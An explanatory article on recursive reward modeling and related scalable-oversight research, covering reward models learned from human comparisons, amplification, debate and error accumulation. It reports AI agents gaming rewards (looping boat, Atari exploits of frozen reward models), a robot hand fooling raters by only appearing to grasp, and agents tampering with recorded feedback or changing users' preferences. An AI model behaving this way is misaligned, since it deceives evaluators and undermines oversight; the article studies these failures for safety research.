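# Recursive reward modeling since DeepMind's 2018 proposal

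## Reward models and the limits of human evaluation

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably judge on their own. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). An agent that people have already trained helps them evaluate the next, more capable agent. RRM builds on reward modeling, a simpler technique that turns human judgments into a training signal. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI tested reward modeling on video games and simulated robots in 2017 and 2018, and their experiments showed both how little human feedback it could need and where it failed.

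### Why most tasks come without a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and takes an action, such as a joystick movement. A reward function assigns a number to what happened, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to maximize the total reward. These rewards are the agent's only information about what its designers want.

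Games suit this arrangement because they have a score. Leike and colleagues contrast them with answering emails, software engineering and running a business, where the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. A designer can still try to write a formula for success, but an agent may maximise it without doing what the designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described this kind of failure, and DeepMind (2020) later explained it with the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, and they gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

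This is usually called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If a designer rewards bleach use because it goes along with good cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

Even a reward function that works may be slow to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing one to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The resulting flip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from a person comparing video clips for less than an hour.

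### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reward modeling replaces a hand-written reward formula with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human feedback to predict how good a behavior is. People only need to recognize a backflip, for example, not define or perform one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume, more generally, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

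Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to the deep RL of the time. Their system kept two networks, the policy and the reward model, and ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that the two cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
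3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The reward model has to produce a number for every time step, while the person only ever chooses between whole clips. A formula connects the two. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1, and $R_2$ for the sum over clip 2. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then taken to be

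$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. Suppose that two clips have three steps each, with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 for clip 1 and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for clip 2. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, and the difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the person chooses clip 1, this loss is 0.31 and the model changes little. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the predicted rewards for clip 2 and lowers those for clip 1.

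Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only differences matter in both cases, so the system has to fix the scale of the rewards separately. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71. To choose which pairs to show, they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, although on some tasks this did worse than picking at random.

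The method needed little feedback. A person made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. At an average of three to five seconds per comparison, each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People saw less than 1% of what the agent did. The backflip took about 900 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for a game would cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

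On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to those trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, and for two of the robot tasks one of the researchers did the rating. The results were strong evidence for their time that the method worked at all, but they allow only rough comparisons between human and automatic feedback.

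### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined the problem more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They gave the agent recordings of an expert player to start from on nine Atari games, and used up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it.

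A finished reward model did not significantly help a new agent learn in any of the nine games, although it ought to make learning easier. In three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them. The predicted reward climbed during training while the real game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues plot one run for each of these games, so the plots show that the failure happens but give little evidence of how often. They attribute part of the failure to imprecise timing in the reward model, which tracked the true score fairly well over long stretches of play but less exactly over clips of 25 steps. In some games, an agent could collect reward by exploiting this imprecision.

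A reward model is accurate, at best, on the kind of behavior that people have already rated. RL then shifts the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, including behavior it overrates. The harder the agent optimizes, the further its behavior moves from what people rated. Continued feedback corrects this because raters see clips of the new behavior and mark them down, and the next update lowers the reward for that behavior. In the Atari experiments, automatic labels arrived after every 100,000 steps of play, and human labels about every six hours. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen feedback. With live feedback, they saw temporary drops in the score, particularly when the labels contained errors. They concluded that a human who keeps giving feedback is an effective guard against reward hacking in Atari.

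However, most of the feedback in those experiments came from a program rather than from humans. The program compared clips by the true game score, so it always caught exploits that lost points. The experiments therefore support the claim that live feedback from a reliable judge closes loopholes, but this judge was reliable by design.

### When the judge cannot tell

The runs with human raters already give some indication of the difficulty. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no background in RL, and in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on the contractors' feedback did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's feedback. Some of the gap came from carelessness. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which mattered little in most games but a good deal in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from raters rewarding something other than the score.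 In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over winning points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart.

The tasks in the 2017 experiments were easy to judge. Raters needed only a sentence or two of instructions for the robot tasks, and the Atari raters played each game for five minutes before they began. A rater who misjudged Pong could at least see the whole screen. A more serious failure occurred with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More feedback from the same person at the same camera angle would have made this worse,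 because every comparison rewarded the appearance of a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth. They could do this because they knew what a real grasp was and could find out that this one was false.

The same weakness affects language models, where reward modeling is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A forum post presenting *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which uses the robot hand as its example, notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were trained with variants of RLHF. It argues that RLHF can reward bad behavior wherever that behavior can look better to evaluators than it is.

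A person working alone cannot reliably evaluate some kinds of work. Leike and colleagues note that machine code is too technical for most people to check, a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex, and the effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem arrive too late. On tasks like these, the rater's choice between two outcomes may carry no information about which is better, or may favor the one that is better presented. The reward model then learns the rater's errors, and continued feedback from that person does not correct them.

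### Scalable oversight and two early proposals

Researchers call this difficulty scalable oversight, though the term originally had a narrower meaning. Amodei and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or can consult someone who does, but can evaluate behavior against it only infrequently. In their example, a cleaning robot should ideally satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the office. Such an inspection is impractical after every training episode, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these diverge from the real goal. Among other remedies, they suggested training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of evaluations, which is close to what the 2017 experiments did.

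The meaning of "scalable oversight" later widened. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two obstacles that it addresses, that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that some behavior is too complex for people to evaluate well. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the research area as supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Reward modeling greatly reduces the expense, since a few hours of comparisons can replace thousands of hours of watching, but by itself it does not help with behavior that people cannot judge. The term now mostly refers to supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, and to the methods researchers propose for doing so.

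Two such methods, both from OpenAI, were already public when the DeepMind paper appeared. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to several copies of the current model and combining the replies. The model is then trained to give the combined answers itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round. In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers.

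*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to win a debate in which they answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model said the most true and useful things. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper left to be settled by experiment. The paper's one trial used images of handwritten digits. The judge saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

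A hand-written program split up the questions in the amplification study, and an image classifier judged the debates in the debate study, so no people served as judges in either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their amplification results did not show whether people can break real tasks into parts.

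## The 2018 proposal and what would test it

DeepMind published its answer to the problem in November 2018, a month after the amplification paper and six months after the debate paper. Leike and colleagues devoted most of the paper to ordinary reward modeling, how it might fail, and possible remedies. Recursive reward modeling takes up one subsection of about two pages, with examples but no experiment.

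Leike and colleagues wrote that they could not promise success and that readers should not take the paper for a plan that would achieve alignment once carried out. They offered a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale. They also narrowed the problem to one agent serving one user, leaving aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh the preferences of different people.

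### How one agent helps to train the next

The procedure starts with reward modeling as it stood in 2017, with a person judging the first agent, $A_1$, without help. At each later step $k$, the agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the person evaluate what $A_k$ has done, and these assisted judgments train the reward model for $A_k$.

$A_{k-1}$ learns to help people evaluate results on the task of $A_k$, rather than learning a weaker version of that task. In a chain of three agents, for example, $A_3$ writes a novel, $A_2$ helps a reader judge the novel, and $A_1$ helps the reader judge $A_2$'s help. The survey *AI Alignment* describes the same loop but numbers the agents from $A_0$.

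Recursive reward modeling keeps the reward model and RL algorithm of ordinary reward modeling and changes only the source of the feedback. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents feedback as the output of a process that takes in the agent's past behavior and the person's preferences, and it includes the earlier agents in that process. Techniques that improve ordinary reward modeling should therefore carry over to the recursive kind. But a judgment skewed by one of the earlier agents enters the data in the same form as a sound one.

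Leike and colleagues present the training as a sequence because that is easier to understand. They suggest that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents jointly, so that each one learns on the right kind of material. For example, an assistant that learned to review clumsy early drafts may be of little use once the novel-writing agent has improved. The agents may also share parameters, or even be copies of a single agent that play different parts in an adversarial game.

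An assistant might help by supplying background information, summarizing large amounts of data, interpreting the internal workings of $A_k$, or solving smaller problems that the person has separated out. Leike and colleagues also note that people who want to block an agent's dangerous actions outright first have to know which actions are dangerous, and that in some domains they may need assistants to identify them.

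The 2018 proposal's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Feedback on whole novels is slow and expensive because someone has to read each one in full. An assistant could summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and produces much less text. Most educated people could do them, so a person can train the assistant with ordinary reward modeling. Some of these jobs are still harder to judge than they look, however, because someone who has not read the novel cannot easily tell whether a summary leaves out an important chapter.

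The other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Another agent reviews whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported, and whether the paper is clear, interesting and new. Leike and colleagues point out that a large network of peer reviewers already does this kind of evaluation routinely, and that it often takes much less work than the research. This is reassuring only to the extent that peer review is reliable.

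The 2018 proposal compares recursive reward modeling to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. The user takes part at every level, teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to evaluate, and giving instructions to the chief executive. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no single person could do, or even evaluate quickly.

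### Two assumptions

Leike and colleagues rest the proposal on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want. Given enough labeled examples, machine learning has also done well with other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. Some intentions may have no precise definition, so learning them would be the only option. Leike and colleagues accept that current models are easily fooled by inputs designed to mislead them and do poorly on unfamiliar data. They consider these weaknesses relevant to the assumption but don't think they contradict it.

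If a reward model captures what the user wants, it should also capture what the user does not want, such as an agent that interferes with its off switch or causes needless damage along the way. Leike and colleagues hoped to deal with all such problems at once, and they gave a short argument that this is possible in principle. If there are histories of actions and observations in which the agent avoids these problems, a reward function that rewards the agent only for staying within that set of histories would make an optimal agent behave well. The argument does not settle whether a neural network can represent such a function, whether it can learn the function from a practical amount of feedback, or whether a real agent would come close enough to the optimum.

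The other assumption, which ordinary reward modeling shares, is that evaluation is often easier than production, in that it takes less labor, less effort or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues note an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where a person has to answer the question to judge whether "yes" is right. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. It is less clear that this helps when an explanation is persuasive but wrong. The assumption became openly disputed once OpenAI's alignment plans relied on it.

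Recursive reward modeling depends more than ordinary reward modeling does on the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues require the task of the assistant $A_{k-1}$ to be simpler, and in a narrower domain, than the task of $A_k$, the agent it helps to evaluate. If evaluation is easier than production, the assistant's task is likely to be simpler, and agents can be trained on harder tasks one step at a time. If evaluating some piece of work is as hard as doing it, the assistant has to be about as capable as the agent it helps to judge, and people are back to training a system whose work they can't judge.

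### Breaking the evaluation into parts

Someone has to decide what to check before any assistant can help. In a 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Leike described how he would do this for an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not take in the whole design, but the expert does know which qualities matter, such as the number of operations per second and how the chip handles heat. For each quality, people train an assistant that produces something they can read, perhaps a report on heat or the result of a speed test. They then combine these into feedback for the agent.

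The report on heat may itself be too complex to judge, in which case people must again work out what makes a good one and who can check each part. Leike would keep dividing the work until he reached jobs that a person can evaluate directly. People then train the agents at the bottom first and move up a level once they are satisfied with them. It would be impractical to run the whole tree of people and assistants on everything the chip designer does, so another model learns to predict the evaluation this process would produce, and that prediction serves as the reward.

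The breakdown has to be exhaustive. Leike and colleagues warn that if people fail to assess some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may optimize it in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. For example, if the chip experts list speed and heat but forget manufacturing cost, the agent has no reason to avoid a design that is too expensive to make. This is the same kind of reward hacking as in the boat race, and it can happen even if every assistant does its job perfectly.

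Leike and colleagues hoped that the method could also help break down evaluations. One agent, $A_2$, might propose a breakdown, while another, $A_1$, criticizes it by pointing out what it omits. People could also judge a breakdown by later real-world outcomes. In the interview a year later, Leike said this was a long way off. He expected human experts to design the breakdowns by hand at first, and thought this could work for many tasks with three to five levels of assistants. Agents would have to propose breakdowns only for tasks so far beyond people that experts no longer knew how to divide them.

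As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and gives more abstract feedback. Leike and colleagues call this leverage, and say that users would leave details to the assistants only once they trusted them. But all the feedback still begins with human judgment. Leike doubted that the method suits subjects like moral philosophy, where there are few facts to check a claim against. A person can say whether a new book on ethics is original or makes intuitive sense, but Leike did not know how anyone would judge whether it changed their values in the right direction.

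Wei Dai raised a more general objection in the comments on Vika's (2018) *New safety research agenda*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper. He pointed out that people's judgment is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and that an AI that rapidly changed its user's surroundings could push the user far outside that range. Leike called the problem obviously important but outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with what he considered the hardest technical part, aligning a single agent with a single user. Wei Dai did not think the two problems could be separated. If someone's preferences make sense only in familiar situations, an agent that follows them faithfully into unfamiliar ones has arguably not served that person. Recursive reward modeling is exposed to this objection because its purpose is to extend people's judgment into areas they do not know.

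### A plan and an objection

Leike and colleagues also argued, by analogy with logic and complexity theory, that recursion widens the range of tasks that people can supervise. Complexity theory studies how much computation different problems need. One of its central classes, NP, contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Their example is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is quick, but finding one can take exponential time in the worst case with known algorithms.

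Ordinary reward modeling has the same form. The agent proposes a behavior $x$, and the person applies a test $\varphi$ to it, which for simplicity has only two results, pass or fail. The agent is looking for a solution to

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

which reads "there is an $x$ that passes the test". With an assistant, the formula gains a second part:

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

This means that there is an $x$ that passes the test for every $y$. $A_2$ proposes $x$, and $A_1$ responds with $y$. The person uses $y$ to judge $x$, and that judgment trains $A_2$. The person also judges how good $y$ was as a response to $x$, which trains $A_1$.

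At least one reader of the forum thread found the formula puzzling, and Leike replied with an example in which $x$ is a plan and $y$ is the largest weakness that the other agent can find in it. The person decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan. In the paper's numbering, $A_2$ makes the plan and wins if it passes, while $A_1$ looks for the weakness and wins if the plan fails. Leike's comment swaps the two numbers.

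Suppose that $A_2$ can propose two plans for moving a company's files to a new server. One is quick and cheap, but a step on page 40 wipes the old server before anyone has checked the copy. The other takes longer but checks the copy first. A manager without help prefers the quick plan, and a reward model that learns from this preference will push $A_2$ towards more plans like it. If $A_1$ points to page 40, the manager can recognize the danger and fail the plan without having to find the flaw unaided. $A_1$ finds only minor problems in the slower plan, so the manager passes it.

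Leike and colleagues concluded that the analogy supports the assumption that evaluation is often easier than production, because most researchers believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. They also concluded that recursive reward modeling might cover a very general range of tasks. Each further level of recursion adds a quantifier ("there is" or "for all") to the formula, and mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers.

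The analogy is loose, for reasons that bear on any test of the method. "For all $y$" requires $A_1$ to find a decisive objection whenever one exists. If $A_1$ overlooks page 40, the bad plan passes, and training rewards $A_2$ for it. Christiano made a similar point in Vika's thread. He noted that finding the best action under an arbitrary reward function is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, and that the difficulty goes up a level if the reward function can call on a solver for such problems, but added that training does not actually find the best action at each step. Irving and colleagues, who introduced the analogy for debate, had also called it only an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach such limits. The formula further assumes that the person applies the test correctly every time. It fits an assistant that raises objections much better than one that checks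 spelling or summarizes a plot.

Researchers disagreed about which class of problems the method corresponds to. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, wrote that recursive reward modeling can reach NP, while a version of debate can reach the far larger class NEXP, in which even checking a solution may take exponential time. In the 2018 analogy, however, a single assistant is enough to go beyond NP, if the usual conjectures hold. Hubinger added that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the difference may matter very little in practice. These results describe ideal agents and give no reason to expect that a particular assistant will help a particular person.

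### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow or die out from step to step. If $A_{k-1}$ makes mistakes, the person's judgments of $A_k$ will contain some of them, and $A_k$ will in turn help train $A_{k+1}$.

A simple calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and not part of the 2018 paper, shows how much depends on the answer. Let $e(k)$ be the share of judgments that are wrong when people evaluate agent $A_k$. Suppose that each step adds 2 percentage points of new error and also passes on the previous error, multiplied by a factor $a$:

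$$e(k) = a \cdot e(k-1) + 0.02, \qquad e(0) = 0$$

| Step $k$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.519 |

If people and assistants catch half of the inherited error, the total levels off at about 0.04. If each step makes the inherited error a fifth larger ($a = 1.2$), more than half of the judgments are wrong after ten steps, which is worse than guessing between two options. By step 14, the formula gives an impossible error rate of over 100%. A real chain would also be less regular, since harder tasks would probably add more new error and $a$ could change along the way.

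All three columns start with the same number because $A_1$ has no assistant to inherit from. Even good results with ordinary reward modeling therefore provide no information about $a$. A second step gives one estimate of $a$, and only a longer chain can show whether it rises as the tasks become harder.

Leike and colleagues suggested that training could correct its own errors by using ensembles of agents, whose separate mistakes might cancel out, or by training agents specifically to look for and counteract mistakes. In the formula, both would lower $a$. If errors stay within a bound and reward modeling produces aligned agents at each step, one could argue for the whole chain by mathematical induction, in which $A_1$ is aligned and each aligned agent leads to an aligned successor. Both conditions were unproven. In December 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that there had not been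 much work on how errors accumulate, and experiments measuring the success of chained oversight came only in 2025 and 2026.

### How it differs from amplification and debate

Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. In the forum thread, Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's research agenda, and noted that an earlier post by Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Leike answered that he was not entirely sure, and that his team had understood amplification to be something quite different while they were developing the idea.

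In reply, Christiano defined iterated amplification as any method that alternates between making an agent more capable and training an efficient new agent on what the amplified system produces. The result should be aligned if both steps preserve alignment and the amplified system is always smart enough to train its successor. Christiano wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this definition, though he understood that the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently. His paper with Shlegeris and Amodei had mentioned something very close. They suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the assisted expert and training the model by RL, instead of having it copy the expert's answers. The DeepMind paper developed this variant in more detail and named it, so it is fairer to see recursive reward modeling as a branch of amplification than as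 a rival.

Leike's team had originally understood amplification as what their paper calls "imitating expert reasoning". A model learns to answer questions the way an expert would, by asking itself smaller ones. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, it might ask for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops store them. The model learns from the expert's steps, whereas in recursive reward modeling people evaluate the outcome and optionally comment on the reasoning.

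The forum reader who asked about the quantifiers had mixed up these two methods. His example was an agent that computes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by adding 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and then the two results. Leike answered that this is how one would imitate an expert. Under recursive reward modeling, the agent can compute the sum in any way, and people divide up only the job of checking it.

Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning aims at agents that are easier to interpret and trust. However, it might not compete economically with recursive reward modeling, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and on whether the task is easier to evaluate than to do. An agent that only imitates a person can hardly do better than that person, except by being faster and more consistent, while an agent trained on outcomes can find a method that no expert would have thought of. *AI Alignment*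 adds that feedback may be more reliable than demonstrations and simpler to obtain. An agent that is free to find new methods is also free to exploit the reward model, which is why the reliability of the assisted judgments matters so much.

Debate resembles the plan-and-objection version of recursive reward modeling, and the two are nearly the same if the proposing and objecting agents are copies that train against each other. Leike noted in the thread that in recursive reward modeling, the judgments do not have to be a simple win or loss, the person is closer to the training process, and the agents can work with more than text. In the paper, Leike and colleagues asked whether, in debate, telling the truth is still easier than lying when nobody can readily check the statements, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are much better than they are at persuasion and deception.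 Experiments would have to answer both questions, which also apply to recursive reward modeling whenever the assistant's help consists of arguments.

Christiano wrote that he and Irving considered debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, in that probably either both will work or neither will. He saw this as a reason to study the questions they have in common. Leike later told the Future of Life Institute that his team differed in emphasis from researchers at OpenAI and the organization Ought. Those researchers mostly discussed question-answering systems, while his team wanted to train agents that take sequences of actions in the world.

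| | Imitating expert reasoning | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's part | Splits a question and combines the answers | Reads the debate and picks a winner | Judges an outcome, with help |
| The AI's help | Answers the smaller questions | Argues for an answer and attacks the opponent's | Summarizes, checks, finds flaws, solves sub-problems |
| How the new model learns | By copying the assisted answers | By playing against itself for the judge's verdict | By RL against a model of the assisted judgments |
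| What has to be true | People can break up the questions that matter | Refuting a lie is easier than lying | Evaluating is easier than producing, and the checks cover everything important |

### Four conditions for a direct test

Good tasks for testing recursive reward modeling are hard to find. In the 2019 interview, Leike said the task has to be too difficult for people to evaluate directly, or the recursion would be unnecessary, but still easy enough for current systems to learn. He called these requirements very nearly contradictory.

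One way around this is to handicap the people on purpose. In Leike's example, researchers would pretend that chess has no built-in way to tell who has won, and rely on an amateur to judge whether a position is checkmate. An assistant could make this much easier by coloring the squares that are under threat. To measure the results, researchers could use a method that Leike and colleagues had already proposed in the 2018 paper. It uses games and simulations that come with a reward function, hides that function from the learning algorithm, and then uses it to check how well the learned reward model has done. Leike was not enthusiastic about chess, because machine learning could already play it and a success would not impress anyone. He also thought that easier experiments could show how training copes with wrong labels.

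The 2018 paper does not define what would count as a test of the whole method. The four conditions below are this report's own, taken from the steps of the procedure. A "direct test" is an experiment that meets all four.

1. **Researchers train an assistant with reward modeling to help people evaluate something.** In the proposal, the assistant learns its job from human feedback, just as its successors do. An off-the-shelf model that writes useful comments may show that help is possible, but it does not show that this kind of training produces it.
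2. **Feedback from the people it assists trains a reward model.** It is not enough for people to judge more accurately with help, because their judgments also have to become a training signal. If a program or a weaker model stands in for the people, the experiment can test the machinery but not whether people can make use of the help.
3. **Researchers train a further agent by RL against that reward model, and compare it with an agent trained on unassisted feedback, using known answers.** RL matters here because it searches for behavior that the reward model overrates, as the frozen reward models in Atari showed. The comparison shows whether the assistant made any difference, and the known answers, which the raters must not see, show whether the agent became better or only more convincing.
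4. **They repeat the step.** The new agent, or a successor trained in the same way, has to help people evaluate another agent on a harder task. Without this there is only one round of assisted training, and no way to see whether errors shrink or grow along the chain.

The chess experiment could meet the first three conditions if researchers added a player trained on the amateur's unassisted judgments, but it would not meet the fourth. Leike observed that it amounts to two separate reward modeling tasks, coloring the squares and playing the game, and the chain ends with the player. To extend the chain, researchers would have to use the player to help people judge something harder than chess moves, such as an agent's written analysis of grandmaster games, and they would need correct analyses to compare it with. Each additional step requires a harder task whose answers are already known.

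## DeepMind's follow-up and the first criticisms, 2019 to 2022

A year after DeepMind published the proposal, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling was "basically only in the idea stage". He led DeepMind's agent alignment team, which was trying to work out how to scale reward modeling. He saw no hope of building a tree of agents unless a single step of ordinary reward modeling worked well. He thought a good time to try the recursion would be when researchers had used ordinary reward modeling on so many tasks that they were running out of ones people could judge directly, or when someone found a learnable task that had to be broken down. Until then, researchers could study many of the crucial parts separately.

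DeepMind's 2018 paper listed five obstacles to scaling ordinary reward modeling: the amount of feedback it needs, feedback that covers the wrong kinds of behavior, reward hacking, outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and agents that fail to learn good behavior from a good reward model. Three DeepMind papers from 2019 and 2020 addressed obstacles on this list. Two language-model projects from 2022 came closer to the recursive step.

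### Asking about behavior that never happened

In the Atari experiments, people could correct an exploit only after the agent had found it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tried to catch such errors earlier by asking about behavior that no agent had yet carried out. Reddy did the work during an internship at DeepMind, and Leike was a coauthor. Their method, ReQueST, first uses random actions to train a model of how the environment responds. The model then generates short sequences of behavior, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The labels train a group of reward models, and the cycle repeats until their predictions settle. An agent acts on the learned rewards only after that.

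ReQueST generates four kinds of sequences for the user to label. Some are the ones the reward models disagree on most, so the user's answer is informative. Others have the highest predicted reward, which brings up behavior the models may be overrating. A third group has the lowest predicted reward, to check that the models detect danger, and a fourth is unlike anything the user has already labeled.

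The clearest result comes from a navigation task on a flat map, with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. The agent starts beside the goal in training and beside the trap in the test. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. An approach adapted from the 2017 method, which uses feedback only on what the agent does in training, did not learn about any unsafe positions, and its agents failed 75% of the time.

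Reddy and colleagues had designed the map so that the older approach would rarely come across the trap, and the size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about other tasks. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with the same training and test conditions, where it worked best when the invented sequences stayed realistic. All the users in these experiments were programs that labeled behavior with the true reward function. The experiments did not test whether a person can judge an imagined scene as reliably, which matters for any method that asks people about situations they have never seen.

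### Feedback that the agent can alter

An agent can also interfere with the feedback itself, which researchers call tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns to change its user's preferences to make the user easier to satisfy. In the proposed remedy, the supervisor rates how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the rating for the current step. The agent also draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and only the answer is used in training.

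Suppose an agent can either collect apples, which the supervisor rates 1, or push a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the system records. An ordinary agent receives 1 for apples and 10 for the button, so it learns to push the button. Now suppose the agent separately draws the action it takes and the action it asks the supervisor about, choosing each option half of the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to every recorded rating, whichever action the agent asked about. Apples average 6 and the button averages 5, so the agent learns to collect apples. In general, if the distortion does not depend on which action the agent asks about, it cancels out of the average update.

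That condition is strong. If the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button itself, the button averages 5 and apples average 1, so the agent learns to push the button. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many real situations would break the condition. They suspect that the method may still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions. In the example, apples have the higher average rating when the agent pushes the button less than 10% of the time.

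The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the system stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted tampering in an episode whenever the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
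| Approval without decoupling (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Agent trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The figures are averages over two training runs. The approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the feedback was reliable by design, as in ReQueST's experiments. Real supervisors would have a harder job because they would have to imagine the results of actions the agent did not take.

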